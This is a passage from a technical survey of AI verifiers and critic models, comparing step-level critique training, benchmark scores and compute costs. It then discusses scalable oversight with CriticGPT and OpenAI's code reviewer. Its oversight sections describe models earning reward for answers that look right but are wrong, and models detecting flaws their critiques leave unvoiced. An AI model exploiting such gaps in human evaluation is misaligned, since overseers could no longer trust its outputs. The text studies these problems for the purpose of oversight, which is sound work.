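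rₜ = p(Yes | x, s₁…sₜ, v₁…vₜ, f₁…fₜ),

where v stands for the written analyses with their code and f for the outputs.

The step labels come from sampled continuations, with a correction for the problem that a solver may recover from a wrong step. *GenPRM* compares the success rate of continuations before and after each step:

Pₜ = (success rate after step t) / (success rate before step t).

A step counts as correct if Pₜ is at least 0.8. If 60% of continuations succeed before a step and 30% succeed after it, Pₜ is 0.5 and the step counts as wrong. The usual hard label would mark it correct because some continuations still succeed. Average F1 on ProcessBench was 75.2% with the new labels and 73.2% with hard labels. Raising the threshold to 1 lowered F1 to 72.3%, perhaps because the measured success rate often drops slightly by chance after a harmless step.

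QwQ-32B, a later version of the model used for ThinkPRM, wrote the training critiques. The team threw out a whole solution if QwQ-32B's verdict on any step disagreed with the label from continuations. This removed about half the data and left 23,000 examples, all from MATH.

The 7-billion-parameter version of GenPRM gives the clearest evidence of how much each part of the critique contributes (average F1 on ProcessBench; the versions that write use a vote over eight critiques):

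| What the verifier writes before its verdict | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Code only, with its output | 69.6 |
| Analysis only | 78.8 |
| Analysis and code, with its output | 80.5 |

The analysis alone gained almost 19 points over a bare verdict, and adding code gained another 1.7. Voting accounts for only part of the improvement, since a single critique with code already scored 75.2%. Most of the improvement was in finding errors, and voting helped more on Olympiad problems than on grade-school ones.

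All four versions trained on the same solutions and labels, which makes this a better test than most of whether writing critiques helps. It may still exaggerate the benefit, because GenPRM's base models had already learned to reason at length, and training one to answer in a single word keeps it from using its main strength.

### A fixed list of checks

*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prescribes what the critique has to cover. The verifier reviews the earlier steps, explains what the current step is for, traces where its data come from, checks that it is consistent with the earlier steps, and checks the calculation. It answers "Is the step correct (Yes/No)?" only after completing this analysis.

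The review of earlier steps helps catch errors of omission. One ProcessBench problem defines an emirp as an integer that gives a prime when its digits are reversed, and asks for the smallest two-digit prime that is not an emirp. The right answer is 19, because 91 is 7 × 13. The solver identifies 19 as prime but does not reverse it, then finds that 32 is not prime and answers 23. The step's statements about 23 are all true, and two scalar scorers gave it 0.99 and 0.86. R-PRM went back over the earlier primes, flagged that the solver had not checked them all, and gave the step 0.05.

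To build the training data, the team had Llama 3.3 70B write four analyses of each PRM800K case and kept those that agreed with the human label, about 289,000 in all. After training on these, the model scored 65.2% on ProcessBench. The team then used the analyses that had reached the wrong verdict as well, in a method called direct preference optimisation. Its loss for each pair of analyses is

−log σ(β log [π(right)/π₀(right)] − β log [π(wrong)/π₀(wrong)]),

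where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an analysis, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β controls the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the analysis with the right verdict becomes more likely relative to the one with the wrong verdict. This raised the score to 70.4% with no new labels.

A scalar scorer trained on the same human labels scored 56.5%, so R-PRM's lead is almost 14 points. (The paper gives 58.5% and a lead of 11.9, but the scorer's four results average 56.5.) Unlike the scalar scorer, R-PRM benefited from the 70-billion-parameter model's analyses and from averaging ten analyses per step.

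On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets, part of the gain came at the expense of correct solutions (per cent):

| Verifier | Errors located | Correct solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar scorer, same labels | 29.8 | 86.1 | 44.3 |
| R-PRM, supervised training only | 40.1 | 75.5 | 52.3 |
| R-PRM, with preference training | 55.5 | 65.6 | 60.1 |

The final model locates nearly twice as many errors as the scalar scorer, but it also raises a false alarm on 34% of correct solutions, compared with the scorer's 14%. It still has a higher F1 because the scalar scorer's weakness was that it missed errors. A person who has to follow up every alarm might prefer the scalar scorer.

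R-PRM had a large lead in finding errors but only a small one in choosing answers. Across six mathematics test sets, it chose a correct solution out of eight 49.6% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the scalar scorer and 48.0% for a plain majority vote. A perfect chooser would have reached 61.4%.

### Critiques of critiques

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) address a different problem, the tendency of prompted critics to repeat the solver's reasoning and then approve it. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique each step separately, then critique the step again, either by another method or by looking for flaws in its first critique. They kept a solution only if the second verdict on every step matched the human label, then had the model merge the two critiques of each step into one.

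The result was about 4,500 long critiques covering 27,806 steps. The first critique had given the wrong verdict on 3% of the correct steps and 14% of the incorrect ones, so the second look mattered most for incorrect steps. The team discarded cases where the second look changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, so these counts exclude them.

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these critiques raised its average F1 over six test sets from 34.1% to 54.1%. The team then used reinforcement learning. The model writes several critiques of the same solution, and each earns a reward of 1 if it names the right first error (or correctly finds none) and 0 otherwise. Training makes a critique more likely in proportion to its advantage,

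A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two critiques out of eight are right, each of them gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. No one has to write a model critique for this stage, so the verifier can find ways of checking that were not in its training examples.

With 40,700 human-labelled solutions, F1 rose to 67.1%. With 14,200 solutions labelled automatically from sampled continuations, it rose to 63.5%. For the automatic labels, the team kept a flawed solution only if more than half of the continuations succeeded from every step before the error and none succeeded from the error onward. The automatic labels did well given that there were about a third as many. However, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size, scored 63.4% when only prompted, about the same as the ordinary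 model scored with automatic labels after two stages of verifier training.

A longer critique can still be wrong. One problem in the DeepCritic paper asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solver calls them x, x + 2, x + 4 and x + 6, sets 4x + 12 = y², and claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The untrained model repeats the claim and accepts it. DeepCritic substitutes y = 2k, gets x = k² − 3, and rejects the claim as too strong, because y only has to be even. But the claim is correct, because x is even, so k must be odd, which makes both y − 2 and y + 2 divisible by 4. Yang and colleagues present DeepCritic's critique as a success.

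But x must also be even. That makes k odd, so the solver's claim that y − 2 and y + 2 are both multiples of 4 is correct. DeepCritic's weaker condition would allow y = 4, which gives the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7. The solution may deserve criticism for not justifying the claim, but the reason given in the critique is false.

A solver can also use critiques to revise its work. When DeepCritic, a 7-billion-parameter model, critiqued a 72-billion-parameter solver on MATH-500, the solver's accuracy rose from 77% to 82%. The revisions corrected 35 solutions but made 10 correct ones wrong. GenPRM's critiques raised the average accuracy of two solvers from 45.7% to 51.5% over three rounds of revision, while the solvers' own critiques raised it only to 46.1%.

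These gains need careful interpretation, because a critic that works out the answer can reveal it in the critique. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often ignored an instruction to stop at the first error and continued to the correct answer. It produced larger gains than DeepCritic on MATH-500, and the DeepCritic paper reports those gains separately for this reason.

### Labels without known answers

All of these systems depend on human labels or known answers at some point in training. ScalePRM replaces both with repeated checking. Qwen3-32B checked eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, 16 times per solution, and the majority verdict on each step became the label. For each solution, one critique chosen at random from those that agreed with the majority on every step became a training example for a 14-billion-parameter verifier.

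They also tried a majority vote on the whole solution, and a sequential method in which the model criticises its own critique and merges the two. A hybrid applies the sequential method to a critique chosen by the whole-solution vote. *ScalePRM* trains two verifiers on each kind of label, one that gives only its verdicts and one that writes a reason before each verdict (average F1 on ProcessBench):

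| Source of the training labels | Verdicts only | Verdicts with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, with the known answer in view | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Majority on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Hybrid of majority and self-criticism | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Majority on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Repeated checking is more accurate than a single check. When the ScalePRM team labelled 788 steps by hand, their labels matched the majority verdict for each step 89% of the time and single checks 76% of the time. The method also did slightly better than checks that used the known answer, even though those checks had more information. According to the team, the answer anchors the verifier, which then passes bad steps in solutions that end correctly and rejects good steps in solutions that do not. GenRM benefited from reference solutions, but it judged only whole solutions by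 their final answers, where anchoring does little harm.

The two columns give evidence against the accuracy view, since the verifier that wrote no reasons did better with every kind of label, by 1.6 to 4.1 points. GenPRM, in contrast, found a gain of 15 points from writing a single critique. The base models most likely explain the difference. GenPRM was built on reasoning models, and ScalePRM on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had no reasoning training. When a model reasons poorly in writing, errors in its critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. The DeepCritic results fit this explanation, since prompted reasoning models were far better critics than ordinary models of the same size. The explanation is still a guess, because none of these experiments changes only the base model.

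The order reversed when the ScalePRM team used the verifiers to reward a solver during training. The solver averaged 47.4% accuracy over six test sets with the verifier that wrote reasons, 44.1% with the one that did not, and 43.9% with rewards based on known answers. The reward was only the verifier's final yes or no, so the solver never received the written reasons, although the team credits their richer feedback for the gain. Writing the reasons must instead have made the final verdict more accurate on the solver's work or harder for the solver to fool. The size of the effect is uncertain, because on the three test sets that the team tracked during training, the lead was about 3 points in the final results and about 7 in the training curves.

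### The systems side by side

Except for ThinkPRM, these verifiers can be compared on the standard ProcessBench score. (The DeepCritic figures are lower than those above because they leave out two other test sets.)

| Verifier | Critiques averaged or put to a vote | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GenPRM-7B | 8 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-7B | 1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scalar | none | 73.5 |
| R-PRM-7B | 10 | 70.4 |
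| ScalePRM-14B, verdicts only | none | 67.5 |
| DeepCritic-7B, human labels | 1 | 66.3 |
| ScalePRM-14B, with reasons | 1 | 65.7 |
| DeepCritic-7B, automatic labels | 1 | 61.9 |
| Scalar scorer trained on PRM800K, 7B | none | 56.5 |

The scalar scorer in third place is the main complication in these results. Its developers trained it on a much larger set of labels and kept only those on which sampled continuations and a language model agreed. It has the same number of parameters as R-PRM and DeepCritic, beats both, and comes within 2 points of a single GenPRM critique. A model can therefore judge steps well without writing anything if it has enough good labels. Writing critiques seems to let a model do as well with far fewer labels, provided that the base model is already good at reasoning.

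All of these are small models, and none reaches the 87.9% that o1-mini scored in 2024 with only a prompt.

### What a step score means

A score of 0.7 from a scalar scorer looks like a degree of belief. The ThinkPRM paper notes that generative verifiers tend to give scores very close to 0 or 1, which makes it hard to rank solutions that have all received a "yes". By the time the model reaches its verdict, it has usually written a conclusion, and the verdict only has to agree with it. The probability of "yes" then measures how well the verdict fits the critique and is only weak evidence that the critique is right.

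The verdict can also leave out doubts expressed in the critique. When the ThinkPRM team prompted R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to check an incorrect geometry solution, the model's critique described one symmetry argument as "hand-wavy" and expressed uncertainty about whether two angles were 45°. The model still approved the solution with a "yes, but with some reservations", of which only the "yes" counted.

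Averaging several critiques brings back some of the lost detail. In one R-PRM example, the solver takes the cube root of (12t)² and gets 12t^(2/3), forgetting to take the root of 12² as well. Two scalar scorers gave the step 0.94 and 0.87. R-PRM's score was 0.30, about what one would expect if three of its ten analyses had approved the step. With so few critiques, the average is imprecise. If each critique has a probability p of approving the step, the standard deviation of the average over K critiques is roughly

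√(p(1 − p)/K),

which for p = 0.3 and K = 10 is about 0.14.

She et al. point to another advantage of R-PRM: its F1 hardly changes with the threshold for calling a step correct. A scalar scorer trained on the same labels was more sensitive. On PRMBench, a test covering nine kinds of reasoning flaw, the scalar scorer did 8.2 points worse at the usual threshold of 0.5 than at its best threshold. R-PRM's stability is convenient, but it isn't evidence of calibration, which would mean, for example, that about 30% of the steps scored 0.3 are correct. If nearly all scores lie close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 changes few verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are right.

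*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* is an attempt to measure how uncertain a verifier is about each step. A simple measure is the entropy of the verdicts over repeated critiques,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when the critiques split evenly and 0 when they all agree. A developer could send the steps with high entropy to a person or a stronger model. This would catch the cube-root step, where H is about 0.88 if three of ten analyses approved it. Like averaging, it would miss a mistake that the verifier makes every time.

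## The oversight case: critiques written for a human judge

Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several responses to the same request, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training pushes the assistant toward responses that the reward model scores highly. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that this works because people can usually judge a response faster and more easily than they could write an ideal one. For example, someone who can't write a good program can still reward one if they can recognise it. The oversight view concerns what to do when people can't recognise a good response.

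### The argument

Evaluators' random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but mistakes that many evaluators share do not. The reward model learns them as preferences, and the assistant then gets high scores for answers that look right but are wrong in ways people miss. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to study critiques. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the problem gets worse as models improve, because their remaining mistakes are harder to see. People's ability to spot mistakes therefore limits how far this kind of training can go.

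The next premise is that checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding one. Saunders and colleagues illustrate this with a logic puzzle in which the solver assigns true or false to each of several variables so that every clause in a long list holds. Confirming a solution means checking every clause. In one example, the critique identifies the clause "not g, or f, or a" as unsatisfied. The solution sets g to true and both f and a to false, so a reader can confirm the flaw from those three values alone.

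*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested the premise on people. Its 32 annotators worked on multiple-choice exam questions. Some answered from scratch, some compared two other people's answers and wrote a critique, and some read two such critiques and judged between them. On school mathematics, accuracy was 66.3% for answering, 82.5% for critiquing and 90.6% for judging critiques, with about 15 minutes per question in each role. Part of that rise comes from having other people's work to read. To allow for this, the team took a majority vote among enough answers to match the total labour. This raised answering to 81.8% and cut the lead of judging critiques from 24 points to 9. Judging critiques still came first or tied for first in all five subjects, although on a civil-service exam its lead was about 2 points, or one or two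 questions out of 64.

The evidence is weaker for critiques written by a model. On harder questions, the annotators alone scored 43.8% in mathematics and 34.4% in English. They scored 68.8% and 67.2% when they compared two answers from Qwen2.5-72B, and 70.3% and 64.1% when they also saw the model's critiques of those answers. With a smaller Qwen model, critiques added 3 points in mathematics and 8 in English. The differences from adding critiques amount to only a few questions, so most of the measurable help came from seeing the model's answers.

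A written critique gives a human judge a specific claim to check, which a score does not. In one of the examples for CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for code, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". Its solution tested whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT commented that this was insecure, because users could get around it with symlinks (files that redirect to another location) or with similarly named folders. The judge can confirm the point about names in seconds, since "/safedir-old/passwords.txt" begins with "/safedir" but lies outside it. A scalar step scorer might have given the same line 0.1, leaving the judge to work out why. The judge should also check the suggested fix, because CriticGPT proposed comparing the two paths folder by folder, which blocks similarly named folders but not symlinks.

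Saunders and colleagues add a stronger reason to prefer critiques to scores. Suppose there is a common kind of security hole that nobody knows about. A scorer trained on human labels learns to pass code with that hole, because the labellers passed it. A critic may still describe the hole, if it can predict that a person would recognise the problem once someone pointed it out. The critique could then correct the human's judgement.

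From these premises, the oversight view concludes that critiques extend what people can supervise. Let V(q, a, c) be 1 if a person who reads question q, answer a and critique c accepts that c describes a real flaw, and 0 otherwise. With an ideal critic, the person should approve the answer only if

V(q, a, c) = 0 for every critique c.

The critic searches for objections, and the person only has to judge whether they are valid. Saunders and colleagues compare this with complexity theory, which sorts problems by how hard they are to solve and to check. Ordinary human evaluation corresponds to problems whose solutions a limited checker can verify directly. Adding a critic extends the range to problems of the form "there is an answer to which no valid objection exists", which are believed to be harder. A second critic, trained to criticise critiques, would extend it further.

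The conclusion depends heavily on the phrase "every critique". If the critic misses a flaw or can't express it, the person has nothing to check and may approve a bad answer. Critiques therefore protect a careful reader from false alarms better than from omissions. Saunders and colleagues also concede that checking a critique is sometimes no easier than judging the answer. For example, a critique of a climate plan may rest on an economic forecast, and checking that forecast may require a prediction about the climate.

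### Finding flaws in summaries

The critics in the human experiments write for a reader. Unlike step verifiers, they comment on whatever seems wrong instead of giving a verdict on each step. Researchers measure their success by how many flaws the reader finds, which critique the reader prefers, or whether the reader changes the code, not by whether the critic names the earliest error. This method can test a critic on work that has no answer key, but it can also reward a critique for being convincing.

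Saunders and colleagues trained models on human examples to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story, and to criticise such summaries. In a typical case, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting is a video game, since the king is "Minecraft Steve". The same model learned both tasks, so the critic had learned everything the summariser had.

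In the main experiment, paid labellers listed every flaw they could find in summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques written by the model, ranked by its estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt or edit them. The labellers with help found about 50% more flaws. For summaries written by the model, they found flaws in 78% of cases, compared with 54% without help, and gave an average rating of 4.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.6 without help.

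A labeller who accepts every suggestion would also report more flaws, real or not. To rule this out, the team had people write misleading summaries, each with a planted flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The writers of these summaries also judged the other flaws that labellers reported. The share they considered valid was similar with help (71%) and without (73%), while the number of valid flaws per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help, so labellers were not simply accepting every suggestion.

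However, the largest increase was in critiques of minor flaws, and most of the added critiques pointed out missing content, while fewer pointed out factual errors. People can also do the task unaided in about ten minutes, as Saunders and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment supports the argument only for work that people can already evaluate.

Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Before the main experiment, the team asked labellers which of two answers was better and scored their choices against the combined judgement of five unassisted people. Critiques written by humans significantly improved the labellers' accuracy, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and within the noise. The team dropped the test because it needed too much labelling. RLHF usually relies on this kind of comparison, so the weaker result matters more for training than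 the 50% figure.

### Flaws a model detects but does not voice

An ideal critic would describe every flaw it can detect. To measure how close their models came, Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers. In the first, the team kept the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and the team kept the answer with the less serious problem. If the first method leads to better choices, the model detects something that its critiques leave out.

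For summaries, the probabilities led to better choices than the critiques, even though only the critique method included a human check. The gap was about the same for small and large models. The logic puzzle gave the same result, but the critiques did better on long addition and multiple-choice reading questions.

The gap could arise even if the models mentioned every error they noticed. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a careless labeller's writing style and mark the summary down without identifying any flaw. A scalar scorer can use that cue, perhaps rightly, but a critic would have no specific flaw to point out. When good judgement depends on such cues, a developer has to choose between a more accurate score and a less complete set of reasons that a person can check.

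### How people taught CriticGPT by inserting bugs

Two years later, OpenAI tried the idea on code that ChatGPT wrote for real users. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to quote parts of a program and comment on each. They trained it with RLHF, using people's ratings of critiques.

Rating critiques is difficult when nobody knows what is wrong with the code. Raters may be unable to verify an obscure claim, may not notice that every critique has missed the worst bug, and may spend much of their time on code with no serious problems. The team therefore had contractors take programs written by ChatGPT, add a subtle bug to each, and explain the bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs hard to find, the team asked them to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

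The same contractor then compared three model-written critiques with their own explanation. They rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained invented problems or nitpicks (trivial complaints), and how good it was overall. Because the contractor knew of at least one real bug, they could notice when a well-written critique missed it. Raters agreed with one another more often when they had a reference bug to look for. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

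The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained on the overall ratings. By a rough extrapolation, a larger model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch bugs at the same rate.

### Thoroughness against invented problems

A critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include one that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues search over possible critiques after training, which lets the user choose the balance.

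This is a beam search in which CriticGPT adds one comment per round, each starting with a quoted piece of the code, and the reward model does the scoring. The first of four rounds produces four critiques, and each later round extends the best two in four ways. That gives 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques of different lengths, from which the search picks the one with the highest value of

R + λh,

where R is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages and λ is a bonus for each one. Suppose one critique has a score of 2.0 and two comments, and another has a score of 1.4 and five comments. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, and the shorter critique wins. With λ = 0.3, they are 2.6 and 2.9, and the longer one does. The standard version of CriticGPT used a setting that produced four comments on average.

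The team did not know which balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms is best for training. To find out, they would have had to run a separate round of RLHF at each setting and compare the resulting assistants, which was too expensive. R-PRM's preference training involved a similar trade-off, but F1 fixed the balance in advance. When a person reads the critique, the right balance depends on how much time a false alarm wastes and how often the reader believes it.

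### What CriticGPT achieved with reviewers

CriticGPT caught many more inserted code bugs than the contractors did. The contractors came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues think some people could beat the model. They attribute the contractors' results mainly to short reviews, and then to unfamiliar libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

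Inserted bugs resemble those that CriticGPT trained on, so naturally occurring errors are a better test. For this, the team used ChatGPT's own mistakes, all of which a person had already caught once. Other contractors then compared critiques without knowing who had written them (share of comparisons won, with 69% confidence intervals):

| Comparison on naturally occurring errors | First-named preferred |
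|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person alone | 62.8% (60.5–65.1) |
| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% (58.0–62.8) |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT prompted to critique | 62.7% (59.6–65.8) |

The familiar 63% figure is CriticGPT's result against people in the paper's abstract, but its result against ChatGPT in OpenAI's summary.

Contractors in the teams started from a critique written by CriticGPT. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often reworded them or added their own. The teams' critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than unaided people's. No search setting made CriticGPT alone as thorough with so few invented problems and nitpicks. People therefore contributed mainly by removing false claims, the easier task that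 the oversight argument assigns to them. But raters preferred the teams' critiques to unaided ones no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's to unaided ones, so the experiment gives little evidence that a team beats CriticGPT alone.

Two further experiments are closer to how a developer would use a critic. In one, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training responses that one person had rated flawless, most of them not about code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the response with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a flaw that substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers who saw no critiques gave "flawless" responses ratings that low only 6% of the time. The fourfold difference overstates how much the critique helped the reader, because the 24% covers only responses in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some readers may also have been persuaded to give a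 lower rating than the response deserved. The result is still good evidence that the critic can direct people to responses worth checking again.

The other experiment had correct answers to compare against. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct without running any code. CriticGPT's critiques did not help them significantly. The team suspects that the critic was at a disadvantage, since ChatGPT had made many attempts to find a correct solution while each solution got only one critique. The experiment used an early version of the critic without the search, so the result may not hold for stronger versions. Still, it is the only one of these experiments to test whether a critique improves a person's final decision, measured against an objective standard.

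McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, CriticGPT-style critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A critic can therefore describe flaws that a yes-or-no classifier misses, so the gap Saunders and colleagues measured between the flaws a model detects and those it describes does not reliably show everything a model could report.

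### When readers trust the critic too much

The oversight argument assumes that people check a critique before they accept it. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading critiques with invented problems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, warns more generally that a rater who receives an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the model, which removes the benefit of having a person involved.

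Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured this at Google DeepMind with people who checked facts in sentences written by Gemini, Google's assistant. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team showed different groups different parts of its output. They concentrated on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right 60.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters.

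Raters who saw the reasoning and the verdict were right 86% of the time when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters on the same sentences. When the fact-checker was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right, and they did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy rose significantly, to 73.3%.

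This is a hard test, because the team deliberately chose sentences on which the assistant was weak. A critic that is right 95% of the time could help people even if they followed it blindly. But a generative step verifier also writes reasons followed by a verdict. Hiding the verdict may not be enough, since raters who saw the reasoning without the verdict did not improve significantly either. For a mathematical solution, the closest equivalent to a quotation would be a check that the reader can repeat, such as the test at 30° in the cosine problem or the output of GenPRM's code.

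The help also did not last. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the complete output with its confidence score made raters less accurate. An experiment on newcomers may therefore overstate how much critiques help experienced reviewers.

People who read the same critique may also stop judging independently. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four reviewers read the same AI critique of a research paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is far too little to establish an effect, and the critique may have made the ratings more accurate. But if reviewers agree because they relied on the same critique, a majority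 vote among them will not remove its mistakes.

### A reviewer that engineers use every day

By late 2025, OpenAI had moved from experiments with critics to a product. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer trained as part of two of the company's Codex models, which write software. It comments on pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a project. Unlike CriticGPT, which saw only a question and a short answer, the new reviewer can read the whole project and run code, so it can find a bug that arises only because a change conflicts with a file elsewhere in the project. In tests, GPT-5 found a greater number of serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had this access, and special training improved the results further.

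The team chose precision (few false alarms) over recall (few missed bugs), because engineers stop using a noisy reviewer. They weigh a possible comment by

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verify − P(incorrect) × C_false,

where C_saved is the cost that a correct comment avoids, C_verify is the cost of checking it and C_false is the damage done by a false alarm. Rearranging this shows that a comment is worth making when

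P(correct) > (C_verify + C_false) / (C_saved + C_false).

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 15 minutes. If the bug would waste two hours, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 15% chance of being right (20/135). If the bug would waste only ten minutes, the chance has to exceed 80% (20/25). A fixed threshold on the verifier's confidence would ignore this difference. Project owners can also adjust the balance by giving the reviewer written instructions.

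Trębacz and colleagues argue that a checker used in training needs the opposite priorities from a reviewer for people. It should catch as many errors as possible and can tolerate false alarms. It may also have extra information about the task, while a reviewer for people has to infer the programmer's intent from incomplete instructions. They therefore treat the two as separate tasks, although they also monitor how well the reviewer grades code in training. This is a practical reason to doubt that one critique can serve accuracy and oversight equally well.

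The reviewer examines every pull request at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. When it comments, the author changes the code in 52.7% of cases, and over 80% of users' reactions to its comments are positive. These figures show that engineers find the comments useful enough to act on in real work, at a far larger scale than in any earlier experiment. They are weaker evidence that the comments are correct. An author may make a harmless change just to satisfy the reviewer, and authors often use Codex to make the change, so the same model may write both the comment and the change.

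The comparison between human and model code matters most for oversight. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues interpret this as showing that the reviewer is about as effective on code from its own underlying model. The gap could also mean that its comments on such code are somewhat worse, or that people care less about code they didn't write. In a separate test on known bugs, reducing the reviewer's computation lowered its recall faster on Codex's code than on human code, which is consistent with worse comments. The test included only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and a person had confirmed, so it could not measure how many bugs both reviewers missed.

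Over-reliance takes a different form here than in the fact-checking study. Trębacz and colleagues worry more about teams that treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety than about engineers who believe a false comment. Favoring precision makes such reviews more common, and they give the engineer no claim to check. OpenAI reports that fewer merged changes have needed bug fixes afterwards, but gives no figures and no comparison with teams working without the reviewer.

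## Does a written critique beat a score at equal cost?

When nobody reads a critique, writing it is worthwhile only if it leads to more correct answers than using the same compute another way. Most of the gains reported so far provide little evidence on whether it does. GenRM's lead, for instance, comes from tests that gave every method the same number of solutions but didn't count the compute used to check them.

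### What 1,024 critiques would buy

Suppose a solver writes 32 solutions to a problem and the verifier writes 32 critiques of each, as GenRM usually does. The verifier has to write 1,024 critiques, whereas a scalar scorer can score the same solutions in 32 forward passes without generating any text.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, turn this into a formula. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, so if one model both solves and verifies, the cost depends on how much text it produces. With one solution as the unit, S solutions with V critiques each cost

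C = S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a critique relative to a solution. The team set λ to 1 for most prompted verifiers and to 2 for trained ones, which write longer critiques. (These are ratios of the maximum lengths allowed, so the true costs may differ somewhat.) For 32 solutions with 32 critiques each, C is 32 × 33 = 1,056 when λ = 1 and 32 × 65 = 2,080 when λ = 2. Without the critiques, the same budget would buy another 1,024 to 2,048 solutions.

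Those extra solutions bring diminishing returns. When Llama 3.1 8B solved MATH problems, self-consistency stopped improving at about 128 solutions. If the most common answer is wrong by then, sampling more solutions usually won't change it. A verifier can still help, because it can pick out a correct answer that only a few solutions reach. Voting should therefore do better at small budgets and critiques at large ones, so it is useful to know the budget at which critiques overtake voting.

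### Critiques against a vote

Singhi and colleagues compared self-consistency (majority voting) with best-of-N at equal compute. They trained two of their verifiers on critiques that GPT-4o had written with the correct solution in view. With 32 critiques per solution, the Llama verifier matched majority voting using a quarter as many solutions. But writing and checking each solution took 65 times as much compute as writing it alone, so the verifier used about 16 times as much compute overall. Across all the numbers of critiques they tried, it needed at least 8 times as much compute to match majority voting.

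The pattern was the same for other models and tests (compute is relative to self-consistency):

| Solver and verifier | Test | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
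| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on MATH | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | GPQA science questions | – | 2.5% | 256× |

Voting did better at the lower budgets in all six comparisons. The gains at high budgets are less certain because the tests used only 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA problems. The 70-billion-parameter model's gains amount to about two problems on each test.

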